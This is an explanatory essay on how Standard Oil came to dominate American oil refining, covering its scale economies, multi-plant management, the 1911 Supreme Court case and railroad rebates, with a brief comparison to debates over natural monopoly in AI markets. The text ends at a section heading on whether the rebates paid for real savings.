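# Standard Oil's cost advantages, and whether scale works the same way in software and AI markets

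## What was Standard Oil, and what does scale have to do with monopoly?

Standard Oil was an American company that refined petroleum, carried it by rail and pipeline, and sold the products. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded it in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870, when it refined at most a tenth of the country's oil. By the end of that decade the company and its allies refined about nine tenths, and they kept most of the business until the Supreme Court broke up the group in 1911.

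Historians and economists still disagree about how this happened. Some credit large, efficient plants that made oil more cheaply than small rivals could. Others point to secret railroad discounts, buyouts of competitors, or sales below cost. The dispute still matters because people now ask similar questions about technology companies. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, traces American worries about large firms from Standard Oil to Google. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, respond to scholars who liken AI to the railroads because a leading model costs a lot to create and little to run.

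### From the first oil well to the trust

The American oil industry began in 1859, when Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania. Refiners were already making kerosene, a lamp fuel, from petroleum they distilled out of coal (Montague 1904, *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company*). Crude oil from the ground let them skip that first distillation. Kerosene remained the chief product for half a century, until gasoline overtook it in 1910. Crude output rose from about 2.5 million barrels in 1865 to 265.8 million in 1914 (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes 1966, *The American Petroleum Industry*). Output of refined products grew 138-fold over the same years, while American manufacturing as a whole grew about 11-fold.

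Opening a refinery took little capital at first because the equipment was primitive and buyers were not particular about quality, as McGee points out in *Predatory Price Cutting*, his 1958 study of the Standard Oil trial record. Lamoreaux adds that newcomers supplied most of the growth in output in the late 1860s and early 1870s. Montague, however, estimates that by the later 1860s better stills, tank cars and pipelines had raised the capital needed for an efficient business to about $500,000, and says weaker firms were already failing. Both descriptions may be right, since a refinery that was easy to open could still be expensive to run.

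Rockefeller began refining on a small scale in 1865. Two years later he merged five related businesses into one firm, and in 1870 he and his partners reorganised it as the Standard Oil Company of Ohio, with $1 million of capital. They then began buying competitors. The federal government later alleged that by 1872 they had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries. Over the following decades, by the government's count, Standard bought 123 refineries across the country. It dismantled at least 75 of them and eventually produced a much larger volume of oil at only 20 sites.

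Ohio law did not let one corporation own stock in another, so Standard's lawyers used a trust to combine its companies. In January 1882 the owners of forty corporations handed their stock to nine trustees, who ran the companies as a single business and issued certificates in return. The Ohio Supreme Court voided the agreement in 1892. In 1899 the owners put the businesses under the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, a holding company (a firm whose main purpose is to own shares in other firms). New Jersey had recently changed its law to allow such companies.

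### How much of the industry did it control?

McGee takes his figures for Standard Oil's share of refining from testimony in the federal lawsuit: about 10% in 1870, 90 to 95% in 1879, and probably 75% in 1888. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose articles did much to turn the public against the company, gives different numbers in *The History of the Standard Oil Company*. So does the summary of the government's case in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911).

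| Date | Share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 4% | Refined oil | Montague |
| 1870 | about 10% | Refining | Testimony of a Standard executive, in McGee |
| 1877–78 | 95% | Refined oil under Standard's control | Montague |
| 1879 | 90–95% | Refined output of Standard and firms "in harmony" with it | Trial testimony, in McGee |
| By 1882 | 90% | Producing, shipping, refining and selling | Government allegation, in U.S. Supreme Court |
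| 1888 | probably 75% | Refining | Testimony of the same executive, in McGee |
| 1898 | about 83% | Petroleum products (20 of 24 million barrels) | Tarbell |

These figures are hard to compare. McGee wrote that it was unclear what the 1879 data meant and that much work remained. The 1879 figure includes allied firms and the 1888 figure may not, so part of the apparent drop could come from a change in what the witnesses were counting. John Archbold, the executive who gave the 1870 and 1888 estimates, was defending his company against a charge of monopoly and had reason to keep the later number low.

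Tarbell's figure of 83% has a similar problem. She reports that a third of the oil Standard did not make in 1898 came from the Tidewater Company, in which Standard held a large minority stake. Counting Tidewater as an ally raises Standard's share to about 89%. The government's 90% cannot be right as it stands, because it includes the production of crude oil, and Standard produced none until 1889. Nobody disputes that Standard's share rose sharply during the 1870s, and any explanation based on efficient plants has to account for the speed of that rise.

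### The case of 1911

The federal government sued on 15 November 1906 under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise. It alleged a conspiracy that went back to 1870. According to the government, Standard had:

- taken rebates and other favours from the railroads;
- used its control of pipelines against competitors;
- cut prices in particular places to suppress a rival;
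- spied on competitors and run sham "independent" companies;
- divided the country into districts so that its own subsidiaries never competed.

The government also pointed to "enormous and unreasonable profits" as a sign of the company's power.

Standard's lawyers replied that the business had grown through skill and lawful competition, and had sold petroleum products to the public far more cheaply than would otherwise have been possible. One also argued that the nature of the oil business made a great corporation "an economic necessity". This is close to what economists now mean by a natural monopoly.

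The Court ruled against Standard on 15 May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that bringing so many companies under one owner created a presumption that the owners meant to dominate the industry, and that their conduct made the presumption conclusive. He used the accusations about the early years only as evidence of intent, and expressly declined to weigh the merits of each one. He said he was persuaded by the purchase of potential competitors, the absorption of transport and the division of the country into sales districts. The government had also accused Standard of local price cutting, but White didn't mention it in that passage. Leslie's *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (2012) nonetheless counts selling below cost among the practices that the Court condemned.

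The opinion also introduced the "rule of reason". In the 1890s the Court had read the Sherman Act as a ban on every restraint of trade. White now held that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, and that judges must decide which restraints are unreasonable. As Lamoreaux explains, price-fixing agreements between separate firms remained illegal in themselves, but a single large company did not break the law merely by being large. The government had to show that the company owed its position to excluding others rather than to what White called "normal methods of industrial development".

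Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law but objected to the new rule. He argued that Congress had written "every contract" and that the Court had no right to add the word "unreasonable".

The Court gave the holding company at least six months to return its subsidiaries' shares to its own stockholders. This produced some 34 separate companies, according to *Reappraising Standard Oil*, a 2025 Cato Institute article hostile to the judgment. By the time of the breakup, newer rivals had cut Standard's share of refining to less than 70%.

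White did not try to work out what Standard's oil cost to make or how much consumers had been harmed. The judgment therefore established that the company had broken the law, but not whether its size lowered its costs.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

A larger firm can have lower costs per unit because some costs are fixed, meaning they do not change with the amount sold. Building a refinery is a fixed cost, and so is training an AI model. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units, and it falls as output grows because the fixed cost is spread over more units. Economists call this an economy of scale.

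A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib, who draw on the economist William Baumol, state the condition in symbols. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would split that quantity into Q1 and Q2, then the market is a natural monopoly when

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing the output.

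Suppose every firm in a market must pay a fixed cost of 100, plus 1 for each unit it makes. If buyers want 100 units, one firm can supply them for 200. Two firms would each pay the fixed cost, bringing the total to 300. The table shows what happens as the market grows.

| Units sold | Total cost with one firm | Total cost with two firms | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
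| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,200 | 1% |

The second firm always adds exactly 100 to total cost, so Baumol's condition holds in every row, and the market is formally a natural monopoly at any size. But at 10,000 units, a single firm's advantage has almost vanished. So knowing that a market meets the definition is of little use without knowing how large the saving is.

Minimum efficient scale is a more practical measure. It is the smallest output at which cost per unit stops falling noticeably. In this example, a firm that makes 2,000 units has an average cost of 1.05, and further growth can't bring that below 1. If a difference of 5% is too small to matter, then 2,000 units is the minimum efficient scale, and a market of 10,000 has room for five efficient firms.

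Lamoreaux applies this test to Standard and concludes that the minimum efficient scale of refining was well below the company's capacity. American output of refined oil nearly quadrupled between 1869 and the end of the 1870s, according to the index that Williamson and his co-authors use. If the efficient size of a refinery had stayed the same, there should have been room for more refiners by the end of the decade, but one group took nearly the whole market. Scale could still explain this if the efficient size grew as fast as the market did, or if the savings came from running many plants together.

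The example also assumes that the fixed cost stays at 100 as the market grows. If it instead rises in proportion to sales, a firm in the market of 10,000 units must first spend 10,000. Supplying the market then costs 20,000 with one firm and 30,000 with two, so the second firm again adds 50% to the total. Market growth therefore weakens a natural monopoly only if the cost of entry does not rise in step with it.

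A newcomer also has to consider how its entry would affect prices. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If somebody built a second one, competition would push the price down to the marginal cost, and neither owner would ever earn back the cost of the building, so a sensible investor would stay out. The same could happen in the market of 10,000 units if two rivals fought until the price reached 1, since each would lose its fixed cost of 100. But both would break even at a price of 1.02, so they could stay in business by competing very slightly less on price.

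### Three ways to undersell a rival

A firm can set a price its competitors cannot match if its real costs are lower, its suppliers give it better terms, or it is willing to lose money.

To start with lower costs, suppose one firm sells 9,000 units in the market of 10,000 and a rival sells the other 1,000. The large firm's average cost is about 1.01 and the small one's is 1.10. At a price of 1.05, the large firm makes a profit while its rival loses money. This is limit pricing, which means charging more than one's own cost but less than rivals' costs, so that they cannot profitably enter or stay. Large refineries did find savings of this sort in the 1870s. Montague describes how they began to make their own barrels, cans and sulphuric acid, and to turn waste into lubricants and wax. He also notes that large refiners in general adopted these methods, so the methods cannot explain why Standard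 in particular pulled ahead.

Better terms from suppliers work differently, because they lower a firm's costs without making its plant more efficient. Suppose two refiners have identical plants, but the railroad refunds one of them part of the published freight rate. This refund, called a rebate, lets the favoured refiner sell for less. Freight was a large enough expense for rebates to matter. In 1879, according to Williamson and his co-authors, carrying and storing crude on its way to the refinery made up about 27% of the value of refined products, while the refiners' own work added less than 15%, so a fifth off carriage and storage was worth more than the same percentage cut in refining costs.

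Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that help from the railroads made Standard's dominance possible. According to the Cato Institute article, however, a large shipper that could fill whole trains was cheaper to serve. On that view, the rebate passed on a saving to Standard, which got better terms because of its scale.

A firm engages in predatory pricing when it sells below its own cost to drive out competitors and hopes to charge more afterwards. If the large firm in the example cut its price to 0.95, it would lose about 550 on its 9,000 units. It would have to earn that money back by charging high prices once the rival had gone, which economists call recoupment. The government accused Standard of predatory pricing in town after town. McGee searched the trial record and found little evidence of it, but Leslie and others dispute his conclusion.

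All of these look the same to a rival that has to close, but they differ in the seller's costs. McGee concedes that if size alone lowers a firm's costs enough, the case is one of natural monopoly rather than predation. To decide which description fits Standard Oil, we need to know how much the company and its rivals each spent to turn a barrel of crude into kerosene.

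## How much cheaper was large-scale refining, and why?

Nineteenth-century refiners made kerosene by heating crude oil in a still, a closed metal vessel set over a fire. The lightest parts of the oil boiled off first, then the kerosene, then the heavier oils, and workers collected each in turn. They then washed the kerosene with sulphuric acid, water and caustic soda to remove the smell and impurities. Most of a refinery therefore consisted of containers and the pipes between them, and large containers cost less per gallon of capacity than small ones.

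### Why a bigger vessel costs less per barrel

The price of a tank depends mainly on the metal in its walls. Doubling a tank's height and width gives it four times the wall area but eight times the capacity. If the walls stay the same thickness, each barrel of capacity needs half as much metal. Labour and control costs also grow more slowly than capacity, because one worker can watch a large still almost as easily as a small one, and a gauge costs the same on either.

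Surface area grows as the two-thirds power of volume, so engineers sometimes call this the two-thirds rule. Austin Vernon, in *The Standard Oil Story?*, an essay of October 2025, uses a slightly lower exponent that is common in chemical engineering:

cost of large plant ÷ cost of small plant = (capacity of large plant ÷ capacity of small plant)^0.6

Doubling a plant's capacity multiplies its building cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so the cost per barrel of capacity falls by 24%. A plant with twenty times the capacity costs 20^0.6, or about 6, times as much to build, so the cost per barrel of capacity falls by about 70%. With an exponent of two-thirds instead of 0.6, it falls by 63%.

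Vernon estimates that Rockefeller's firms raised their output about twentyfold between 1865 and the end of 1872, and says their costs "could have fallen more than 85%". That would leave less than 15% of the original cost, compared with 30% under the 0.6 rule. Something besides plant size would have had to cut the remaining cost by more than half.

Vernon mentions several possible explanations. Samuel Andrews, the firm's technical expert, kept improving the process until a barrel of crude gave about half a barrel of kerosene. Rockefeller found buyers for by-products, hired a full-time plumber, and bought an oak forest and a barrel-making shop. Better yields alone could account for the gap if they had started low enough. Raising the yield from a quarter of a barrel to half, for example, would double kerosene output with the same stills, fuel and labour. But Vernon gives no starting yield, so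 the 85% is a guess at what was possible.

Even 70% is a high estimate. The rule describes the cost of building one plant, while a refiner's spending on acid and fuel rises more nearly in proportion to output. Rockefeller also got part of the twentyfold increase by buying other refineries in 1872, which did not make the stills any larger. If a firm reaches twenty times its old output with four plants, each five times the size of the original, its capital cost per barrel falls by only 47%.

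### What refiners actually spent

The best-known case for scale is *Scale and Scope* (1990), in which the business historian Alfred Chandler compares large companies in the United States, Britain and Germany. *The Capabilities of Industrial Capitalism* (Langlois 1992) summarises his argument as being that the firms that came to lead their industries were the first to invest in high-volume plants, a distribution network and professional managers together. Writers often cite Chandler for a fall in Standard's cost from about 1.5 cents a gallon, before the trust concentrated production in a few plants, to less than half a cent by 1885.

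Williamson and colleagues used the trial record and government reports to calculate Standard's manufacturing costs, which are roughly the costs of running the refineries, excluding the crude oil.

| Date | Cents per gallon of crude refined |
|---|---|
| 1884 | 0.534 |
| Mid-1890s | 0.39 |
| 1900 | 0.47 |
| 1911 | 0.42 |

The 1884 figure supports the lower of Chandler's two numbers, but a fall of two-thirds within a few years is harder to confirm. Williamson and colleagues estimate that manufacturing costs fell by at least 20 to 25% in real terms over a much longer period, from the early 1870s to the late 1890s. Different units may explain part of the gap. If half the crude becomes kerosene and the whole cost is assigned to kerosene, then 0.534 cents per gallon of crude is 1.07 cents per gallon of kerosene. Comparing an early cost per gallon of kerosene with a later cost per gallon of crude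 would then make costs appear to halve even if they hadn't changed.

Standard's costs also changed for reasons unrelated to scale. Williamson and colleagues attribute the changes after 1884 mainly to cheaper materials, crude that was easier to refine, and refiners' growing skill. Costs had risen by 1900, even though Standard had opened the country's largest refinery by then, because it was using more of the sulphurous crude from Ohio and Indiana.

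Comparing large and small refiners at the same date is a better way to measure the advantage of size. Williamson and colleagues guess that the median Standard plant of 1880 could process 4,500 barrels a day, and the median plant outside the group about 1,000. They conclude that a non-Standard plant's extra manufacturing cost was at most 0.12 to 0.25 cents per gallon of similar crude, and that economies of scale "did not appear to be very extensive".

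The estimated gap is 22 to 47% of Standard's 1884 cost per gallon, well below what the engineers' 0.6 rule would suggest. If all manufacturing costs had followed that rule, a plant 4.5 times smaller would have spent about 80% more per gallon.

Those figures leave out most of the cost of capital, where the 0.6 rule should work best. An efficient refinery in the mid-1880s cost about $100 to build for each barrel of daily capacity. Over a 300-day year, each barrel of daily capacity would process 12,600 gallons, so the investment came to 0.8 cents per gallon of yearly capacity. By the 0.6 rule, the smaller plant would have needed about 1.4 cents. If investors wanted a 10% annual return, the difference adds a little less than 0.07 cents a gallon to the smaller plant's costs. Altogether, the typical rival's costs were perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 cents higher per gallon of crude, when kerosene sold wholesale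 in New York for about 8 cents a gallon.

Such a gap could still decide who survived, because refiners worked on very thin margins. Fetter's *The Standard Oil Trust Continued* reprints some findings from the federal Bureau of Corporations' investigation of the industry in the 1900s. The Bureau estimated that Standard had invested no more than about 2.5 cents in refining for each gallon it produced in a year, so a profit of a quarter of a cent a gallon was enough for a 10% return. If Standard had set its price just high enough to earn that return, a rival whose costs were a quarter of a cent higher would have made no profit. This is the best argument for the importance of plant scale, but it assumes that Standard charged that little and that the rival couldn't build a larger plant.

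The Bureau thought scale mattered little by then. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the Bureau's staff found very little difference between the unit costs of Standard's refineries and those of its larger rivals. They also called the cost differences "insignificant" both among Standard's plants in the East and among its refineries at Cleveland and Lima in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana. The Bureau was building a case against the company, so it had a reason to play down Standard's efficiency. But it conceded that Standard had probably achieved "economies somewhat greater" than a number of smaller firms could have.

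### How large did an efficient refinery have to be?

Scherer points out that Whiting, the giant refinery Standard built in the early 1890s, was a large collection of small stills. Standard planned for 80 of them, each handling about 450 barrels a day, for a total of 36,000. Modern refineries put 200,000 barrels a day through a single still.

Making each vessel larger saves metal, but eighty identical stills need eighty times as much metal as one. By the 0.6 rule, a single still with the capacity of all eighty would have cost about 14 times as much as one of them. Whiting could save money by sharing storage tanks, loading yards and supervisors among its stills, but a rival that processed 1,000 barrels a day could have used two or three stills of the same size.

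Refiners had a technical reason to build this way. They worked in batches, filling a still, boiling off the oil, then emptying the still and starting again. Continuous distillation, in which crude flows in without stopping, makes much larger units practical. American refiners did not adopt it successfully until the twentieth century, and Williamson and colleagues believe adopting it earlier would have made plants significantly larger and more efficient.

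Plants of very different sizes stayed in business. In the mid-1880s they ranged from 40 barrels a day to between 6,500 and 7,500. In 1908, according to evidence in the federal lawsuit, Standard's own plants ranged from 200 barrels a day at Woodland to between 25,000 and 30,000 at Whiting. This range does not prove that size was unimportant, because a small plant can survive for reasons other than low costs, such as a good location or a special product. But Standard would have had little reason to keep a small refinery if they had been prohibitively expensive to run.

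Montague's estimate that an efficient business needed about $500,000 of capital allows a rough calculation of the minimum efficient scale. At the building costs of the mid-1880s, that sum would pay for a plant of 5,000 barrels a day, close to the median Standard refinery. Montague was describing the later 1860s and probably meant all the capital of a business and not only its plant, so 5,000 barrels may be too high for the early years. The table compares it with the country's total refining capacity, as Williamson and colleagues give it. (Their printed table says hundreds of barrels, but the industry's output shows that the figures must be in thousands.)

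| Date | U.S. capacity, barrels a day | Number of 5,000-barrel plants this equals | Number of plants as big as Standard's largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1872–73 | 47,600 | about 10 | not known |
| 1884 | 124,900 | 25 | 17 to 19 |
| 1895–97 | 220,800 | 44 | 6, at Whiting's planned size |
| 1906 | 331,500 | 66 | 11 to 13, at Whiting's size in 1908 |

On these figures, an efficient refinery needed about a tenth of the market when Standard was taking over Cleveland's refineries, and about a twenty-fifth in 1884. Even if only a plant as big as Whiting was fully efficient, such a plant would have needed about a sixth of the market in the mid-1890s. The country had room for at least six efficient refiners at each date, and usually many more.

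A new refiner also needed roughly as much money as other manufacturers did. Williamson and colleagues put the average investment per refinery in 1904 at $1.4 million. A sample of 336 industrial companies from a 1906 investors' manual had average capital of $1.5 million.

New firms did enter. Kotani (1998), in *The Growth and Reorganization of Refining Capacity around the Formation Period*, reports that independent refiners raised their share of capacity from 9% in 1881 to 23% in 1884, just as Standard was reorganising its plants. Given the totals above, independent capacity more than tripled, from about 8,800 to 28,700 barrels a day. Many of the new plants made lubricants using crude from the Bradford field in Pennsylvania, so not all of them competed directly with Standard's kerosene. But refiners could build and run plants without belonging to a group that had nine-tenths of the market.

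### Did running many plants together save money?

If all of Standard's savings had come from the size of each plant, separate owners of its 20 or so refineries could have achieved the same savings. Efficiency can explain a 90% share only if a single owner could run the plants more cheaply than several owners could.

A company that owns many plants can close the inefficient ones and run the rest at full capacity. In the chapter *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, Tarbell describes how Charles Lockhart, a Standard ally, began taking over about 25 refineries around Pittsburgh in 1874. Some were modern plants, while others had antiquated stills that held ten barrels. The owner of a tiny refinery could make a profit by acting as his own stillman, pipe-fitter and foreman, but Lockhart would have had to hire people for those jobs, so he sold the equipment from such refineries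 for scrap. In Cleveland, according to Vernon, Standard scrapped all but six of the refineries it bought.

Moving oil from half-empty plants to full ones spreads the fixed costs over more barrels. Refineries across the country used only 78% of their working capacity in 1884, which made fixed costs per barrel 28% higher than at full capacity. Competition would also have closed many of the weak refineries, but more slowly, because their owners would have kept running them as long as the price covered fuel, labour and crude.

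Closing plants can raise prices as well as lower costs. Tarbell considered Lockhart's decision good management, but she believed that Standard had bought its rivals precisely so that "there might be less oil made". In 1876 the Cleveland refiners Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle agreed to make no more than 85,000 barrels a year, less than half their capacity of 180,000, in return for a share in Standard's freight rebates.

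A manager at the explosives maker du Pont argued, in a letter Langlois quotes from Chandler's book, that a firm could run its plants more cheaply if it did *not* own the whole industry. If demand falls from 100 units to 80, a company that owns everything has to leave a fifth of its plant idle. A company that owns 60% and has the lowest costs can keep making 60 units while its rivals cut back from 40 to 20. On this reasoning, the benefit of keeping plants full justifies being the largest and lowest-cost producer, but not having 90% of the market.

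Barrels offered a larger saving than anything in the refinery itself. In 1873 a barrel cost about 4 cents for each gallon of kerosene it held, more than the crude oil used to make the kerosene. Standard made its own barrels for 2.5 cents a gallon, according to Tarbell. The saving of 1.5 cents a gallon was several times the extra cost of refining in a small plant. But other large refiners also made their own barrels, and the saving mattered less as tank cars replaced barrels.

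Standard also sought much smaller savings. Improving the overlap of its barrel hoops saved $15,000 in 1901, and slightly enlarging its tanks saved about $50,000 a year. The Cato Institute article repeats the story that the company saved hundreds of thousands of dollars over time by removing one drop of solder from each export can. The company maintained that such savings were worth pursuing only in a very large business, since someone has to design a better hoop whether the firm makes a thousand barrels or three million.

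Spread over Standard's 1898 output of about 840 million gallons, the savings on hoops and tanks together come to less than a hundredth of a cent a gallon. It would take dozens of such improvements to match the advantage of a larger refinery.

Making cans had a larger efficient scale than refining. Tarbell visited a Standard factory in New York that could produce 70,000 five-gallon cans a day for kerosene going to Asia and South America. In 1865 a man and a boy could solder 850 cans a day, and by 1893 three men with machines could do 24,000. Filling 70,000 cans took about 8,300 barrels of kerosene, more than the largest refinery of the mid-1880s could make in a day. But a small refiner did not have to make its own cans if it could buy them from a specialist that supplied many firms. Langlois similarly criticises Chandler for concentrating on what large corporations could do and paying too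 little attention to what markets could do.

Standard's managers may have been a more important advantage. Every refinery in the group sent Rockefeller a detailed monthly statement of its operations, and head office compared the statements and told the managers how they ranked. If the Acme works at Titusville refined more cheaply than the others for several months, the other managers went there to learn how. A firm with one plant could not make such comparisons. The system may explain why the Bureau found so little difference in cost among Standard's refineries. But the Bureau also found that the larger independents had much the same costs, so it must have been possible to learn the lessons outside the group.

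Local delivery also became cheaper with volume. The Bureau noted that a seller could afford to run tank wagons to shops only if it sold a lot of oil in each town. That gives one firm an advantage in a small town, but different firms could serve different towns.

### The sulphur problem

Standard's lawyers put the most emphasis on a chemical process for removing sulphur from oil. In the 1880s Rockefeller bought oil properties around Lima, Ohio, where the crude contained so much sulphur that its kerosene stank and blackened lamp glass. The German-born chemist Herman Frasch found that metal oxides would absorb the sulphur. Standard bought his company and patent, hired him, and spent about $200,000 on further experiments. By October 1888 it was making kerosene it could sell from Lima crude.

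Research of this kind is a fixed cost, which a large refiner can spread over many more barrels. If Whiting ran 25,000 barrels a day for 300 days, the $200,000 would be less than 3 cents a barrel on one year's output, compared with 67 cents for a refinery running 1,000 barrels a day. Crude sold for 15 to 48 cents a barrel at the well in those years, so no small firm could have paid for the experiments out of the oil it refined in one year. It could have licensed the method instead of developing its own, but Standard owned the patent.

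Scherer thinks Standard deserves less credit for the episode than its lawyers claimed. Frasch had made the basic discovery while running a small business in Ontario, after Standard's own attempts had failed. Scherer also searched the patent records for 1875 to 1899 and could trace at most 12% of 443 refining patents to Standard companies, although the group did most of the country's refining. The true share could be higher, because Standard may have bought other inventions after their patents were issued.

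Central control could also delay improvements. Around 1909 William Burton, the head of production at Standard's Indiana company, developed a way to get much more gasoline from each barrel by breaking down heavier oils with heat. His company asked Standard's head office in New York for $1 million to install the process, but was refused because head office thought it too risky. The Indiana company went ahead after the breakup made it independent. By 1920, refiners had produced 91 million barrels of gasoline with the process.

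### Which savings came early enough?

Standard was already dominant in 1879, three years before the trust, nine years before the Frasch process worked and more than ten years before Whiting. These may have lowered its later costs, but they cannot explain how it became dominant.

Rockefeller's early start in large refineries, the barrel works, and the closure of weak plants in Cleveland and Pittsburgh fit the dates. Together they could explain why Standard earned more than the small refiners around it and could afford to buy them. They are much less able to explain why it beat other large refiners in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia and New York, who could use much the same methods. Those refiners also had to ship crude in and kerosene out, and the railroads charged different shippers different rates.

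## How much of the advantage came from railroads and pipelines?

A Cleveland refiner paid to bring crude oil more than 200 miles from the Oil Regions of north-western Pennsylvania, then paid again to send kerosene for export to the Atlantic coast. The railroads published a rate for each journey, but few large shippers paid it. Standard's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the published rates were "merely nominal" (Crane, 2012, *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*). Refiners privately negotiated lower rates, and some got better terms than others.

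### Rebates and drawbacks

Tarbell (1904), in *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, describes a rebate that one of Rockefeller's competitors in Cleveland received. In 1868 or 1869 the firm of Alexander, Scofield and Company complained to a railroad that others were getting better rates. The railroad's agent didn't deny it, and offered the firm a rebate too. From then on the firm paid the published 40 cents a barrel on crude from the Oil Regions, sent in its receipts at the end of each month, and got back 15 cents a barrel.

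A drawback is a payment to one shipper on freight that its competitors send. Suppose the railroad in this example also paid Standard 15 cents for every barrel that a rival shipped at the full 40 cents. Standard would pay 25 cents a barrel on its own oil. If the rival shipped as much as Standard did, the drawbacks would reduce Standard's net freight to 10 cents a barrel, and the railroad would keep 25 cents on every barrel from either firm. (People in the trade often called an ordinary rebate a drawback, which makes some of the testimony confusing.)

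Standard's early rebates came out of competition between railroads. J. H. Devereux, who became vice-president of the Lake Shore Railroad in 1868, later swore that the Pennsylvania Railroad was then trying to make Pittsburgh and Philadelphia the main refining centres. Cleveland's refiners told Devereux they might have to close or move. Only Rockefeller's firm offered to stay and compete if the Lake Shore matched the Pennsylvania's rates, and Devereux gave it a rebate. Tarbell asks why Devereux didn't calm the other refiners by lowering their rates too.

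Alexander never got a rebate on the kerosene he shipped east. The railroad told him he could have Standard's rate if he shipped as much oil as Standard did. In 1870 Standard could refine about 1,500 barrels of crude a day. The whole city could refine 10,000 to 12,000, so the other 25 or so firms averaged roughly 400 each.

How much Standard saved on these eastern shipments is uncertain. Alexander said his own rate never fell below $1.33 a barrel, and that people in Cleveland commonly believed Standard paid 90 cents. Henry Flagler, one of Rockefeller's partners, testified that Standard's 1870 rate had varied with the season between $1.20 and $1.60, with no rebate. Alexander's 90-cent figure was a rumour, while Flagler had the contract to show, but Flagler also had more reason to make the rate look high.

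### The South Improvement Company

In the autumn of 1871 the leading railroads and a group of large refiners planned a much bigger system of discounts through a Pennsylvania corporation called the South Improvement Company. The company was to include a major refiner from each of the four main refining centres. Its contract with the Pennsylvania Railroad, signed on 18 January 1872, appears in the House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* (1888). The table gives some of the contract's rates per barrel.

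| Journey | Rate for everyone else | Rebate | Rate for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, Oil Regions to Cleveland | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Refined oil, Cleveland to New York | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Crude, Oil Regions to New York | $2.56 | $1.06 | $1.50 |
| Refined oil, Oil Regions to New York | $2.92 | $1.32 | $1.60 |

The company would also collect a drawback, equal to the rebate, on every barrel that anyone else shipped. If a Cleveland refiner needed two barrels of crude to make one of kerosene, an outsider would have paid $3.60 in freight for each barrel of kerosene delivered in New York. A member would have paid $2.30, and the company would have received $1.30 for each barrel of kerosene the outsider delivered.

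The railroad also promised in the contract to send the company a daily copy of every oil waybill, which listed the sender, recipient, quantity and destination. It agreed to raise or lower its rates as needed to protect the company "against loss or injury by competition", as far as the law allowed. The contract was to last at least five years.

In return the company agreed to build storage tanks, loading equipment and seaport warehouses, and to refine oil "upon the largest scale practicable". It would also divide the eastbound oil traffic among the railroads, giving 45% to the Pennsylvania and 27.5% each to the Erie and the New York Central.

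One clause allowed the railroad to give the same rebates to any other shipper with equal traffic and facilities. But the company was to combine leading refiners from all the main centres, so no single rival could have met that condition.

The plan leaked before it started. According to Tarbell's chapter *The Oil War of 1872*, a Cleveland shipper named W. H. Doane found on 22 February 1872 that his rate on crude had gone from 35 to 65 cents a barrel without notice. People across the Oil Regions protested, and the railroads abandoned the plan in March, before the company had shipped any oil.

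On 25 March the railroads agreed to treat all shippers alike. In *Laying the Foundations of a Trust*, Tarbell presents evidence that from April Standard was again getting a discount of 25 cents a barrel. In *Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*, the government's lawyer argued that the favoured rates had continued under other arrangements.

Historians disagree about who was to blame. Standard told the Supreme Court that Rockefeller had never believed in the plan and joined only to avoid offending Thomas Scott of the Pennsylvania Railroad. Montague also thought the railroads were partly to blame. But even if Scott invented the scheme, Rockefeller could still have used it against his neighbours.

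### Were the Cleveland refiners forced to sell?

Standard bought most of its Cleveland competitors within a few months, around the time of the contract. Tarbell wrote that Rockefeller and his associates forced them to join the new combination or sell. Standard's lawyers pointed out that the scheme never took effect and that some of the purchases and negotiations dated from late 1871, before anyone had signed the contract.

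Crane finds both answers weak. The parties had settled the business terms by late 1871, and rumours of the deal spread before the signing. A refiner who believed the rumours had reason to sell at once, even if no oil had yet shipped at the new rates. At 47 gallons to the barrel, an extra $1.30 a barrel would have cost an outsider in Cleveland about 2.8 cents per gallon of kerosene.

Crane also draws on Granitz and Klein's evidence that Rockefeller cited the rebates and drawbacks as the reason other refinery owners should sell. These owners worked in the same trade and city, so they already knew how efficient his refinery was, but the railroad contract was new.

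But many of the refiners who sold to Standard were in trouble anyway. Tarbell's own chapter *The Price of Oil* puts the country's refining capacity in 1872 at about 46,000 barrels a day and consumption at 15,000. MasterResource, a blog sympathetic to Standard, reports that kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon in 1870 to 10 cents in 1874. Because the country had about three times the refining capacity it needed, most refineries would have fetched a low price from any buyer, so a low price alone is not evidence of a threat.

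Some competitors who sold to Standard did well. Vernon recounts that Rockefeller began with his most capable competitor in Cleveland, a man named Payne, who became a senior executive and received 4,000 shares in a company that had issued only 10,000 two years earlier. Most of the other sellers also took stock, which later made them rich. According to Vernon, the loudest critics were the few who had taken cash and missed the gains.

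But a later rise in the shares can't show whether the owners felt free to refuse in 1872. Overcapacity explains why many wanted to get out, but it had been building up for years and affected every refining centre, so it doesn't explain why nearly all the owners in one city sold to the same buyer within months. The prospect of ruinous freight rates explains the timing much better. Owners probably sold for both reasons, in proportions that varied from firm to firm.

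### Did the rebates pay for real savings?

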